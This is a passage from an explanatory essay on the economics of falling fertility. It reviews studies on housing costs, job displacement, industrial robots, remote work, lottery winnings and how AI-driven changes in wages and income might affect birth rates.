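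Myers suspects the second, and argues in ProMarket that governments are wasting money on cash and childcare if young people aren't forming relationships. That goes too far, because evidence from Quebec and Israel shows that money affects some couples' decisions. The argument also relies on a guess about relationships that the AT&T study can't test. Among teenagers, the rise in contraception points to the more benign explanation. People in their late twenties are having less sex and have less time left to find a partner, so the loss of wanted children is a more serious possibility for them.

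## How much do housing costs change fertility?

Housing accounts for more of the yearly cost of raising an American child than food, childcare or education does. When house prices rise, another child becomes more expensive for anyone who would need to rent or buy extra space. But homeowners also become richer, and may spend some of the gain on having a child. The overall effect on births depends on how strongly each group responds and on how many people of childbearing age own homes. Some owners lose too. For example, a couple who own a small flat can be worse off if family houses rise in price by more than their flat does.

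### Owners and renters in the United States

Dettling and Kearney (2011), in *House Prices and Birth Rates*, studied 163 metropolitan areas during the housing boom of 1997 to 2006. American birth certificates don't record whether a mother owns her home, so they grouped women by age, race and ethnicity and used the share of homeowners in each group. When local prices rose, births rose most in the groups with the highest share of owners, after adjusting for unemployment, wages and existing trends. Dettling and Kearney (2014), a revised version, found a larger rise in births among owners and a larger fall among non-owners.

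Lovenheim and Mumford (2013) used a long-running survey of American families, which told them who owned a home and how its value had changed.

| Study | Change | Births to owners | Births to non-owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dettling and Kearney, 2011 version | Prices up $10,000 | +2.1% | −0.4% |
| Dettling and Kearney, 2014 version | Prices up $10,000 | +5% | −2.4% |
| Lovenheim and Mumford | Housing wealth up $100,000 | +16% to +18% | No clear effect |

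If the effect is proportional, Lovenheim and Mumford's estimate is a little under 2 per cent per $10,000, close to the 2011 figure for owners. The evidence on renters is less consistent, possibly because renters with no plans to buy are affected by house prices only when rents change too.

The difference between the two versions of Dettling and Kearney's study matters for young people because few of them own homes. On the 2011 figures, a rise in house prices increases births in any group where more than about 16 per cent own homes, but on the 2014 figures the threshold is about 32 per cent.

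Dettling and Kearney estimated in 2011 that the housing boom, which added about $119,000 to the average house price, was associated with a 10 per cent increase in births. This estimate is for annual births, so it may partly reflect owners having planned children sooner. However, Lovenheim and Mumford found evidence that housing wealth also raises the total number of children people have. *Housing Wealth and Fertility in China* (Tan, Ang and colleagues, 2023) found that a 1 per cent increase in housing wealth raised fertility by 0.34 per cent.

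However, owners gain from a boom only once. People who grow up after it start as non-owners and face the higher prices, so the same boom could raise births in one generation and lower them in the next. A crash would not necessarily reverse the effect. *The asymmetric housing wealth effect on childbirth* reports that Lovenheim and Mumford found no statistically significant change in births among owners whose homes lost value, though such owners made up only about 17 per cent of their sample.

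### What would a 10 per cent rise in rents do?

An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing for each 1 per cent change in another. NBER's *The Impact of the Real Estate Market on Fertility* (2012), a summary of Dettling and Kearney's working paper, reports that a 10 per cent rise in house prices lowers births among non-owners by 1 per cent and raises them among owners by 4.5 per cent. The elasticity for non-owners is therefore −0.1. To apply it to rents, we have to assume that renters respond to a rise in rent as non-owners respond to an equal percentage rise in prices:

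$$\text{change in births}\approx -0.1\times 10\%=-1\%.$$

A TFR of 1.6 among renters would fall to 1.584. If half of women of childbearing age rented and owners were unaffected, the overall TFR would fall by only 0.008.

The 2014 estimates imply a larger loss. They put the fall in births among non-owners at 2.4 per cent for each $10,000 rise in house prices. A 10 per cent rise was roughly $21,000 in the original data, so it would lower these births by about 5 per cent. Renters' TFR would then fall by 0.08 and the overall TFR by 0.04, about as much as Spain's baby cheque raised the TFR there.

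This calculation applies whatever makes rents rise, whether building restrictions or AI systems competing with people for land and energy. If house prices also rose by 10 per cent, both sets of estimates imply that births would increase more among owners than they fell among renters. Total births would then rise, so the total alone would not show that renters were having fewer children.

### A lottery for housing credit

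Some Brazilians save for a home through a *consórcio*, a group whose members pay equal monthly instalments into a common fund. Each month the fund gives some members a lump sum to buy, build or improve a home. At least one is chosen by lottery, and others by auction. Everyone keeps paying until every member has had a turn, so the lottery affects only when people get a home.

*Housing and Fertility* (Van Doornik, Fazio and colleagues, 2025) followed 153,155 members from 2002 to 2020 and compared winners with people in the same group who had not yet won. Auctions complicated this comparison because members who could afford to bid dropped out of the lottery. The researchers therefore used Brazil's national lottery numbers, which determine the draws, to simulate who would have won without auctions. They used these simulated wins to isolate the part of real winning that was due to chance.

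Winning raised the number of children by about 3 per cent on average, but the effect depended heavily on age:

- Among people who joined at 20 to 25, winning raised the chance of having children by 2 percentage points, or 32 per cent. It raised the number of children by 0.026, or 33 per cent.
- Among those who joined between 25 and 35, it raised the number of children by 9 to 13 per cent.
- Among those who joined at 40 or over, it had no effect.

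Greater wealth can't easily explain these results, because the *consórcio* holds legal title to the home until the member has finished paying, and members can't borrow against it. Saving on rent doesn't seem to explain them either, since renters responded no more than others. The response was larger among people with low incomes and people in poor or crowded housing. Van Doornik and colleagues conclude that many couples lack adequate space, and represent this with the limit $h/n \ge q$, where $h$ is the amount of housing, adjusted for quality, $n$ is the number of children and $q$ is the minimum each child needs. In this model, a couple with too little housing can't have another child even if they could pay the other costs.

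They also estimated the effect on completed fertility, using members who joined before 40 and had turned 40 by 2020. For someone who joined at 20, each year of waiting meant 0.022 fewer children, so a ten-year wait would mean about 0.22 fewer. This is some of the best evidence that housing affects how many children people have as well as when they have them.

Van Doornik and colleagues describe the ten-year loss as roughly half of lifetime fertility, which implies a total of only about 0.44 children per person, when Brazil's TFR was 1.9 in 2010. Either members have unusually few children or the tax records used to count children miss many of them. The data begin in 2002, so anyone who was 40 by 2020 was at least 22 when they joined. The estimate for 20-year-olds therefore depends on people who joined in their early twenties during the first few years of the data.

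The lottery gave credit to a small number of people who already wanted to buy. If a government gave everyone this credit, buyers would bid up prices unless builders supplied more homes.

### If American rents had stayed at their 1990 level

*Build, Baby, Build* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Couillard, estimates how much of the decline in American fertility is due to housing costs. Nobody can observe what fertility would have been if rents had stayed at their 1990 level, so Couillard built a structural model, a set of equations for how people choose where and with whom to live, and fitted it to census data.

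California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housebuilding, describes how Couillard measured each kind of household's response to rent. Published census tables don't show which households in each neighbourhood combine particular rents, ages and family sizes, so Couillard first reconstructed a plausible population from the totals. Simply comparing households that face different rents would mislead, because people who want large families often choose cheaper places to live. Couillard instead used features of the surrounding area, such as railway noise, which affect a neighbourhood's rents by making the alternatives more or less attractive, without changing the neighbourhood itself. Large families were more sensitive to rent, with a household of six responding about twice as strongly as a person living alone.

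In the model, young adults can stay with their parents, move out or start a family, and they consider their future housing needs. Couillard held their preferences constant, kept rents at 1990 levels and simulated births up to 2020. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Housing costs and fertility* (2025), reports that rising costs since 1990 led to 11 per cent fewer children and account for 51 per cent of the fall in the TFR between the 2000s and the 2010s.

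The American TFR averaged roughly 2.06 in the 2000s and 1.83 in the 2010s, so half of the fall is about 0.12 children per woman. Couillard told the University of Toronto Department of Economics that if rents had stayed flat, the TFR in the 2010s would have been 77 per cent closer to replacement. That figure is higher than half because, in the model, rising rents had already lowered births before the 2010s.

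These estimates depend on people responding to a national rise in rents much as they respond to differences between neighbourhoods. A family facing high rent in one neighbourhood can move to another and still have the child, but it has fewer ways to escape a rise that happens everywhere. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller. Myers and Hooper claim that the iPhone explains a third to a half of the decline from 2007 to 2011. Combined with the 51 per cent, that would leave little for every other cause, although the periods differ and causes that reinforce each other can have shares that add up to more than 100 per cent.

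### Why the number of bedrooms matters

In Couillard's model, spending a subsidy on homes with at least three bedrooms led to 2.3 times as many births as spending the same amount on one-bedroom homes. This result depends on the kind of home builders supply as well as the general level of rents.

In Pacific Research Institute's *Housing costs drove the majority of nation's fertility drop*, Couillard explains that subsidies for one-bedroom flats and for large homes both raise births. Cheaper one-bedroom flats let some people move out of their parents' homes and draw flatmates out of large homes that families could use, but mostly they lead more people to live alone. Subsidies for large homes raise births more because they lower the price of an extra bedroom.

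A separate survey of more than 6,000 Americans found that people who had or wanted children preferred an extra bedroom even when floor space stayed the same. This fits the model's assumption about what families want, but it doesn't show that people would have more children if they had more bedrooms.

### Young adults living with their parents

If high housing costs keep people from starting families, we would expect more young adults to live with their parents. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Map shows where most adults are living with their parents* that a record 25.2 million Americans aged 18 to 34, about one in three, did in 2025. The share is highest in expensive areas such as New York, at 41.3 per cent. Carbonaro also cites an estimate that a renting household on a median income would need 16 years to save for a starter home, twice as long as in 2019.

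But the share of young adults living with their parents has changed little since 2020, even though home prices are now over 30 per cent higher than in 2019. The largest recent increases were in the South and Midwest, traditionally the affordable regions, where the share rose by 1.4 percentage points in 2025, to 32.3 and 31.7 per cent respectively (Gioino, *Going home for Thanksgiving?*, 2026). Housing may have become too expensive there as well, or something else may be keeping young people at home. The Center for Retirement Research's *Why Are More Young Adults Living with Their Parents?* (2026) mentions smartphones as one possibility, because they may keep children closer to their parents. Some people also stay because they have no partner to move in with, so for them living at home is partly a result of the fall in couples.

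The figures for people in their early thirties matter more for completed fertility, because people that age have less time to catch up. Curl (2026) reports in *Record 25 Million Young Adults Live at Home* that 12.7 per cent of Americans aged 30 to 34 lived with their parents in 2025, up from 7.1 per cent in 2000. If each of the extra 5.6 per cent ended up with one child fewer, the average would fall by about 0.06 children. Housing costs can also affect people who have left home by keeping them in shared or small flats, so the total effect could be larger.

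### Where housing stayed cheap

Fertility fell substantially even in places with cheap housing, which suggests that housing costs are not the main cause of low fertility. In the decade after 2007, the TFR in rural American counties fell two-thirds as much as in large metropolitan ones. Even if housing explained all of that difference, it would account for only a third of the metropolitan decline. Rural rents rose too, so housing's share could be larger than a third, but one half looks high.

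Japanese land prices fell for about fifteen years after the property bubble burst in the early 1990s, while the TFR dropped from about 1.5 to below 1.3. House prices in Italy fell through most of the 2010s, and so did births. Incomes stagnated in both countries, so young people gained less from cheaper housing than they would have if incomes had grown. Still, Kearney and Levine have good reason to doubt that housing costs drove a decline that happened in nearly every rich country.

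International comparisons suggest that housing costs may be more closely linked to whether people form couples than to births. *Housing costs and family plans* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of 52 countries in which marriage rates were lower where homes cost more relative to incomes. The link with births was less consistent. The study used national averages, so countries with expensive homes may also differ in other ways that discourage marriage.

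Housing costs could matter a great deal in a few places without explaining the worldwide fall in fertility. A review by the Institute for Family Studies cites a study that attributes 65 per cent of Hong Kong's fertility decline since 1971 to house prices, and a Canadian study in which higher prices raised fertility overall because owners gained so much. The review also notes that in the past, expensive housing delayed first births without reducing the number of children women eventually had. Women now have their first child much later, so the same delay is more likely to leave them with fewer children than they wanted.

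## How much do jobs and automation change fertility?

Whether a couple can afford a home with room for children depends on their income as well as the home's cost. Work also takes time away from raising a child, and people hesitate to start a family if they might lose the job that supports it.

### Income, time and security

In the traditional economic model, higher wages affect fertility differently for men and women. Suppose a woman who earns $40,000 expects to take a year off after a birth. If her pay rises to $50,000, her family has more to spend, but the year off also costs $10,000 more, so she may want more children or fewer. If her husband gets the same raise and takes no time off, the family has more to spend and a birth costs it no extra pay. Better jobs for men should therefore raise births, while better jobs for women could lower them. The difference should be smaller where fathers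 take leave and childcare is cheap.

Job insecurity gives people a reason to delay having children. A couple who expect one bad year can postpone a child and still have as many in the end, but if they expect to earn less for good, they may have fewer. Lasting changes in the labour market are therefore better evidence than short recessions of how jobs affect completed fertility.

### Competition from Chinese factories

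One lasting change was the growth of Chinese exports, which closed many American factories after 1990. *When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) compared 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. A zone was more exposed if its factories in 1990 made the kinds of goods that China went on to export. American demand could also have affected imports, so Autor and colleagues isolated China's part by using its exports to eight other rich countries. They then divided each zone's exposure between men and women according to who worked in those industries.

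The table shows the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in China's share of the market for a zone's goods, about the average rise in a decade. Births are per 1,000 women aged 20 to 39, and the other figures are percentage points.

| Outcome | All industries | Shock to men's jobs | Shock to women's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births per year | −1.54 | −4.65 | +2.01 |
| Young women who are married | −0.95 | −3.57 | +2.03 |
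| Mothers who are unmarried | +0.52 | +3.28 | −2.62 |

The loss of men's jobs reduced births, and the loss of women's jobs raised them, as the traditional model predicts. Autor and colleagues cite earlier work by Schaller, which found that births rose when men's job opportunities improved and fell when women's improved.

Marriage seems to be an important part of the explanation. In Becker's theory, a couple gains most from marrying when one partner earns much more than the other and each specialises, so a fall in men's pay relative to women's makes marriage less worthwhile. The sociologist William Julius Wilson put more weight on men's absolute position and argued that women have fewer men to marry when steady work disappears. In the exposed zones, more young men were neither working nor studying, and their death rates rose relative to women's, mainly because of drugs and alcohol, HIV and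 homicide. Men's position worsened both in absolute terms and relative to women's, so the study can't show which change mattered more.

Between 1990 and 2014, China's share rose by about 2.5 points in the average zone. By these estimates, that would mean almost four fewer births a year per 1,000 women, or about 0.08 fewer children per woman if the lower rates lasted from age 20 to 39. That drop is twice as large as the rise in the TFR that followed Spain's baby cheque. But the estimates compare more exposed zones with less exposed ones. If cheap imports left families everywhere with more money to spend, the national effect would be smaller.

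Lost jobs alone can't easily explain an effect this large. In a zone with 1,000 young women and 1,000 young men, a one-point rise in China's share left about 9 fewer women and 15 fewer men in work. If those 24 people belonged to 24 different couples, the couples would have had about two babies a year at the 1990 birth rate. To account for the estimated fall of 1.5 births a year, they would have had to give up three-quarters of them. More likely, the shock also affected people who kept their jobs or moved to worse ones, by lowering their pay, their chances of marrying or their confidence in the future.

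A shock like the past loss of men's factory jobs might reduce births more today. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, notes that when those jobs disappeared, teenage births sometimes rose in disadvantaged groups and offset part of the fall in births. Teenage births are now so rare that this is less likely to happen again.

### The fracking boom

If worse jobs for men reduce births, better jobs should raise them. Fracking, which breaks up rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas, became profitable in the mid-2000s and brought well-paid work to places with the right geology. Kearney and Wilson (2017) used this boom as a natural experiment in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility*. They followed 2,044 American areas from 1997 to 2012 and predicted each area's production from its geology, because actual drilling could also depend on the local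 economy. They excluded North Dakota and Montana, partly because so many workers had moved to the oilfields there.

For each $1,000 of predicted new production per resident, average pay rose by 4.4 per cent among men without a degree, and births rose by about 6 a year per 1,000 women aged 18 to 34. Even in the most productive areas, predicted production peaked at only $500 to $600 per resident, so births there rose by a little over 3 a year per 1,000 women, or around 3 per cent. Women without degrees accounted for most of the increase.

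Marriage did not increase, and births rose among both married and unmarried women. Kearney and Wilson compared this with the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, when a 10 per cent rise in earnings was instead associated with 7.5 per cent more births to married women, 25.5 per cent fewer to unmarried women, and more marriage. They suggest that social norms had changed by the 2000s, so that couples with more money no longer felt they had to marry before having a child.

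The boom changed more than men's pay. Women's average earnings rose about half as much as men's, and landowners received royalties. A study that Kearney and Wilson cite estimates that royalties and business income brought more money into producing counties than wages did. The result also depends on how Kearney and Wilson treat local trends. When they allowed each area its own trend in births, the increase among married women became much smaller and the increase among unmarried women disappeared. They object that such trends absorb part of the boom's real effect. This is a fair point because the boom built up over several years, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

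### When one partner loses a job

When an industry arrives or leaves, a town changes in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of jobs on fertility. Studies of plant closures can follow the people who lost their jobs. A closure dismisses good and bad workers alike, so who loses a job has little to do with who plans to have children. *The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions* (Huttunen and Kellokumpu, 2016) used Finnish registers to follow couples in which one partner lost a job in a closure. It found three fewer children for every 100 women who lost a job. A man's job loss did not change the number of children the couple had, even though it reduced family income by more than a woman's did.

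An earlier version of the study, Huttunen and Kellokumpu (2012), gives more detail. The plants closed between 1991 and 1993, during a recession in which Finnish unemployment rose from 3 to 17 per cent. The researchers compared these couples with similar ones whose plants stayed open, and followed both groups for at least 11 years, long enough to distinguish births that were postponed from births that never happened. Two years after the closure, women earned 22 per cent less than similar women who had kept their jobs, and men 24 per cent less than similar men. Some of the loss remained after 11 years.

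The fall in births came mainly from highly educated women, which suggests that they feared for their careers. A woman who has just lost a good job may worry that nobody will hire her if she is pregnant or has a baby. If lack of money were the main reason couples had fewer children, a man's job loss should have mattered more.

Austrian evidence fits this explanation. In *Clash of Career and Family*, Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer found that women who lost their jobs had 5 to 10 per cent fewer births over the next three to six years, with most of the drop among white-collar women. Their later paper, *Fertility and Economic Instability* (2013), found that losing a career job reduced births in this group however long the woman was then out of work, while unemployment by itself did not.

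The loss of women's jobs raised births in American factory towns but lowered them in Finland and Austria, probably partly because different kinds of workers lost their jobs. A woman in a professional career may sacrifice much more by having a child while she is out of work than a woman in a low-paid factory job would. Benefits may also matter. Finnish parents on leave receive about 75 per cent of their previous earnings on average, so a woman who loses her job before having a baby can also lose some of her leave pay. The United States has no national scheme of this kind. In the American towns, men's employment also rose relative to women's when women's industries declined, which on Becker's theory would have encouraged marriage.

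The Finnish finding about men covers only those who already had partners. *Male Fertility* (Bratsberg, Kotsadam and Walther, 2021) followed Norwegian men, with or without partners, who were 25 to 35 when their employer went bankrupt, and compared them with their brothers. Fifteen years later, these men had fewer children than their brothers and were less likely to have a partner. They had fallen behind in births in the first five years and never caught up. Job loss may therefore reduce a man's fertility mainly by making it harder for him to find or keep a partner, as the fall in marriage in American factory towns also suggests.

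In recent Norwegian cohorts, 72 per cent of the lowest-earning twentieth of men have no children, compared with 11 per cent of the highest-earning twentieth. By a rough calculation, Bratsberg and colleagues attribute about half of such differences to earnings themselves. But when a man has fewer children because he earns less, total births don't always fall, since a woman who would have had a child with him may have one with someone else. In Norway a smaller group of men now fathers a larger share of the children.

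Results for couples still conflict, even within Scandinavia. *Job loss and births* (Tyagi, Brini and Vignoli, 2026) found that when a Norwegian woman lost her job in a plant closure, the couple became less likely to have a first child within three years. When a man lost his, they became less likely to have a second. Income explained little of the effect of women's job loss and only some of the effect of men's. In a Danish study the paper cites, men's unemployment slightly lowered the chance of a first birth and women's slightly raised it.

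In Finland, losing a job reduced a woman's completed fertility by an average of 0.03 children. If one woman in ten lost her job, average completed fertility would fall by only 0.003 children per woman. That calculation leaves out people who keep their jobs but become more worried about losing them, and in the American towns those people seem to have accounted for much of the fall in fertility.

### Robots in American and European regions

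Industrial robots, which weld, assemble and move materials, have had little effect on the total number of jobs, according to the research reviewed in *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026). Highly educated workers who program robots or supervise automated plants have gained pay and security, while pay for routine work has grown slowly or not at all. Workers who lose their jobs usually find others, but often worse ones.

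Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024) found that US regions with more robots had more divorce, fewer births within marriage and more births outside it. An earlier version of the study also found fewer new marriages, according to Bratsberg and colleagues. The two changes in births at least partly offset each other, so robots changed total fertility less than they changed whether children were born within marriage. Adserà attributes the shift to men's weaker position in the labour market, the same explanation economists give for the effects of Chinese imports.

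Robots' effect on fertility varied across European regions. Matysiak and other colleagues (2023) found that robots reduced fertility in regions that were heavily industrial, had less skilled workers or lagged in technology, while fertility rose in richer regions with more skilled workers. Costanzo (2025) found a different pattern in the timing of births. Robots brought births forward in low-skilled and high-skilled local labour markets and delayed them where most workers had middling skills.

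Regional averages can't show who changed their behaviour. Births might fall in a factory region because assembly workers have fewer children, because young people move away, or because a large fall among assembly workers outweighs a rise among engineers.

### Robots and families in Sweden

Matysiak and colleagues addressed this problem with Swedish registers, which link each person's job, education, marriages and children. From 1994 to 2017, they followed more than three million women and three million men aged 18 to 45. Sweden suits the question because it has more robots per factory worker than almost any other country. Its TFR also fell from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.71 just before the pandemic.

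They measured a worker's exposure by the growth of robots in the worker's industry:

$$\text{APR}_{i,t}=\frac{M_{i,t}-M_{i,1993}}{L_{i,1993}}-g_{i,t}\,\frac{M_{i,1993}}{L_{i,1993}}$$

Here $M_{i,t}$ is the number of robots in industry $i$ in year $t$, $L_{i,1993}$ is the number of workers in 1993, and $g_{i,t}$ is the growth of its output since 1993. Suppose an industry had 10,000 workers and 100 robots in 1993, and now has 400 robots and 50 per cent more output. It has added 300 robots, but it would have added 50 if robots had grown only as fast as output, so its exposure is 250 robots per 10,000 workers. Workers in industries without robots count as having no exposure.

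A simple comparison of industries could mislead. For example, if demand for Swedish cars collapsed, manufacturers might buy robots to cut costs while their workers put off having children because they feared for their jobs. Robots and births would then be correlated even if robots had no effect on births. Matysiak and colleagues therefore used robot growth in the same industry in Finland as an instrumental variable, meaning one that is related to robot growth in Sweden but should have no other connection to births there. As robots become cheaper and better, Finnish and Swedish firms in the same industry both tend to buy more of them. The method uses only the part of Swedish robot growth that Finnish growth predicts.

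The method works if robot growth in the two countries moves together and Finnish robots affect Swedish families only through robots in Sweden. The instrument removes the influence of purely Swedish disturbances, but the second condition is still open to doubt because Finnish and Swedish firms sell in many of the same markets. A worldwide slump in an industry, or new competition from China, could lead firms in both countries to automate and also threaten Swedish jobs directly.

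The table shows how the chance of a first birth changes when robot exposure rises by one standard deviation. The first three rows cover people with jobs. The last row covers people without jobs, at all levels of education, and uses robot exposure in their most recent industry.

| Group | Women, simple estimate | Women, with instrument | Men, simple estimate | Men, with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
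| Upper secondary school or less | +1% | +1% | −6% | −9% |
| Further education, no degree | −3% | −5% | −1% | −2% |
| Degree | +3% | +5% | +5% | +6% |
| Not working | −10% | −12% | −9% | −17% |

When Matysiak and colleagues combined all levels of education, the average effects on fertility among people in work were close to zero, because a rise among graduates offset a fall among others. The instrumental-variable estimates showed much the same pattern.

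The study does not report statistical significance, reasoning that its data cover the whole population. That reason is weak, because robot exposure differs between only about fifteen groups of industries, and an unrelated event in a few of them could alter the results. The standard errors are large enough that all six instrumental estimates for people in work are compatible with no effect on first births. The estimate for men out of work is harder to attribute to chance. Among graduate women, the evidence of an effect is stronger for second births, which rose by 7 per cent.

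The evidence on divorce is the most convincing. In the instrumental-variable estimates, greater exposure to robots raised divorce by 8 per cent among women and men in the least educated group, and lowered it by 17 to 18 per cent among graduates. Robots therefore seem to have made family life less stable for people with less education and more stable for graduates. This adds to a trend in Sweden, where less educated people used to have more children than others and now increasingly have fewer.

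Matysiak and colleagues conclude that robots explain little of the fall in Swedish fertility. The effects are small and mostly limited to people in manufacturing, and the effects on graduates and non-graduates partly cancel out. The largest effects are on people who left work, but few people stay out of work for long because of a robot. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. If a fifth of all men worked in exposed industries and each became 6 per cent less likely to father a first child, first births would fall by about 1 per cent. Even an effect three times as large would be small beside the 14 per cent fall in Sweden's TFR between 2010 and the pandemic.

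The study covers only robots in Sweden, where unions are strong and unemployment benefits are generous. Robots might reduce births more where people who lose their jobs get less help. The study also compares more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so it would miss the effect on births if automation made workers in every industry less secure. Its data end in 2017, before the spread of generative AI, which affects office workers and new graduates more than robots did.

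### Working from home

Computers have also changed where people work. In *Work from Home and Fertility*, Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) used three approaches to study whether people who can work from home have more children.

A survey of workers in 38 countries found that estimated lifetime fertility was 0.32 children per woman higher when both partners worked from home at least one day a week than when neither did, after adjusting for age, job and similar differences. In the United States the gap was 0.47. On average, American working women aged 20 to 39 said that permanently gaining the ability to work from home would raise the number of children they planned by 0.15, and that permanently losing it would lower the number by 0.10.

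The third approach used census survey data on births before and after the pandemic. The pandemic made remote work far more common in some occupations than in others. Davis and colleagues grouped women by occupation and state and measured how the share of job advertisements offering remote work changed between 2017–19 and 2023–24. Among women who were 25 to 40 in 2019, a rise of 10 percentage points in that share went with a 4.5 per cent rise in the chance of having a baby in a given year. If remote work caused this, it added 68,000 American births in 2024, just under 2 per cent of the total. That is about 0.03 children per woman at current birth rates.

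The surveys are weak evidence that working from home causes people to have more children. Women who want children may look for jobs they can do at home, and couples in which both partners have such jobs tend to be better paid. Women's predictions imply a smaller effect than the gap between couples does, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the predictions concern only one partner's job. People may also not do what they say they would do if they had a different job.

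The data on job advertisements deal with part of this problem, because no individual woman chooses how many remote jobs employers advertise in her occupation. But the occupations that went remote were largely professional ones, and the pandemic also affected those workers differently in other ways. Many kept their pay, saved money and moved to larger homes, which could have raised births. They may also have postponed children in 2020 and had them later. A second version of *Work from Home and Fertility*, by Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026), reports that births also rose with remote opportunities in a partner's occupation. This fits the idea that flexible hours help parents share childcare, but partners often work in similar fields, so the same objections apply.

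The German broadband study also suggests the effect is real, because broadband access increased both working from home and births among more educated women. Remote work gives parents more time for a child without reducing their pay, so economic theory predicts that it raises births.

It is less clear whether the effect will last. Some of the rise may reflect earlier births rather than more births, since most of the women in the American data still had years left to have children. The number of remote jobs also depends on employers, and if they call staff back to the office, some of the planned children may never be born.

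## How would AI's effects on work and income change births?

Robots and remote work changed what some people earned and how they spent their days, but nearly all of those people still lived on wages. If AI did most paid work, a couple's income would instead depend on what they owned or what the government paid them, and employers would pay less for their time. A simple economic model shows whether births might then rise or fall. Lotteries and a state dividend, which give people money without work, offer some idea of how large the change might be.

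### Wages, other income and the cost of a child

Suppose a couple would earn $w$ a year if they spent all their available time at work, and receive $d$ from other sources, such as dividends or benefits. Each child takes up a fraction $k$ of their time, which costs them $kw$ in lost pay, and also costs $g$ in money. If the couple spend a fixed share $a$ of their full income on children, the number they have is

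$$n=\frac{a(w+d)}{kw+g}.$$

Let $a=0.3$, $k=0.1$ and $g=5$, with money in thousands of dollars. At a wage of 100 and no other income, the couple have 30 to spend on children, who cost 15 each, so they have 2.0 children. If AI halves their wage to 50, they have 15 to spend. A child now costs 10, because their time is worth less, so they have 1.5 children. If they also receive 50 from elsewhere, they have 30 to spend and a child still costs 10, so they have 3.0 children.

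In this model, whether AI raises or lowers births depends on who receives the income it produces. A transfer of about 17, a third of the lost wage, is enough to bring the couple back to 2.0 children.

The effect of wages also depends on how much other income a family has. A higher wage raises births only when $g>kd$, which here means other income is below 50. When wages fall, families who live on wages have fewer children, while those who live mainly on investments have more because they give up less by staying at home.

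The model leaves out a lot, most importantly norms. It implies that, for a couple with no other income, higher wages always mean more children, but wages have grown enormously since the nineteenth century while families have shrunk. The model can fit that history only if $g$ has risen, because parents spend more on each child, or $a$ has fallen, because people want other things more. If $a$ fell from 0.30 to 0.25, the couple earning 100 would have 1.67 children instead of 2.0, but the formula doesn't explain why $a$ would fall. Most of what Kearney and Levine call shifting priorities would be a change in $a$.

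AI could change $a$ too. People with less work to do might devote more of their lives to a family, or to entertainment that AI has made cheaper and more absorbing. The model also assumes that people already have a partner, although many who lose a job have trouble finding or keeping one. It also leaves out fear about next year's income.

### A model of an economy with AI

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) puts a similar household into a model of a whole economy, where firms use labour, ordinary capital and AI, and wages and dividends adjust. In the main version, an AI improvement that raises output by 0.11 per cent raises wages by about 0.03 per cent and births by very little.

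This result depends on how easily AI can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to AI, firms use about 2 per cent more AI per hour of labour. In the model, AI raises the wage by making each worker more productive and lowers it by taking over workers' tasks. In the main version, where the elasticity is 2, a 10 per cent increase in AI adds 1.38 per cent to the wage through productivity and takes away 1.03 per cent through displacement. The wage therefore rises by 0.35 per cent, while labour's share of total income falls. Above an elasticity of about 3.03, displacement outweighs the productivity gain and wages fall.

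Wabenga Yango considers such a high value implausible because estimates of how easily capital replaces labour run from about 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates come from earlier machines and software, which took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis assumes something close to the exceptional case. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a calculator still needed someone who understood what to calculate, whereas AI may become better than people at nearly all mental work. If they are right, estimates based on older machines are a poor guide to how easily AI could replace labour.

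It is less clear what would happen to births in that case. The paper's abstract says that the effect on fertility reverses once AI replaces labour easily enough, but its simulations show the effect shrinking towards zero. The household's choice in the paper is the formula above with no money cost, $g=0$, which simplifies to

$$n=\frac{a}{k}\left(1+\frac{d}{w}\right).$$

With $g=0$, a change in wages alone does not change births among people without other income. Births depend on other income relative to wages, so they would rise if AI cut wages while dividends held up. But the model assumes that young workers own the firms and receive the dividends, and births could fall in a country where a few people owned the AI companies. The model also simulates only small, temporary improvements in AI, so it is a better guide to the next few years than to an economy that hardly needs workers.

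### What lottery winners did

Income that arrives without work resembles a lottery prize more than a pay rise, because it doesn't increase the pay parents give up when they look after children. *Fortunate Families* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) followed Swedish lottery players who were 18 to 44 when they won. It compared players who had the same chance of each prize, so only luck determined how much each won. For each million kronor won (about $140,000), men had 0.056 more children over the next ten years, a rise of 14 per cent. Women's increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. The sexes differed mainly among winners over 35, probably because women's ability to conceive declines earlier.

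For men and women together, the increase was 0.033 children, barely distinguishable from zero. These players had 0.39 children on average in the ten years after the draw, so the rise was about 8 per cent. Spread over twenty years at 2 per cent interest, a million kronor comes to about 61,000 a year, nearly 40 per cent of the median disposable income Cesarini and colleagues use for comparison. In percentage terms, births therefore rose about a fifth as much as income. In the simple model, a couple living on wages who received an extra 40 per cent of that income from another source would have 40 per cent more children.

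American lottery winners responded even less. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2025) used tax records for 888,000 people who won state lotteries between the ages of 25 and 44. Births rose slightly in the year after a win, mostly among people who had no children yet, but five years later winners had no more children than they would have had anyway. The data rule out an increase of even 0.01 children per $100,000 won. Only prizes over $1 million led to a rise in births, and that rise was barely statistically significant. Bulman and colleagues conclude that governments are unlikely to raise fertility much by giving people money unconditionally.

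The two results conflict less than they seem to, since five years is too short to show how many children a 25-year-old will have. When Cesarini and colleagues averaged the Swedish and American five-year estimates with one from Taiwan, they got just under 0.01 children per $100,000. At that rate, one extra birth within five years takes about $10 million in prize money. Spain's baby cheque cost much less, about €63,400 per extra birth, because parents received it only if they had a baby. Unless a basic income paid more to families with more children, it would be like the prize money, which people receive whether or not they have a baby.

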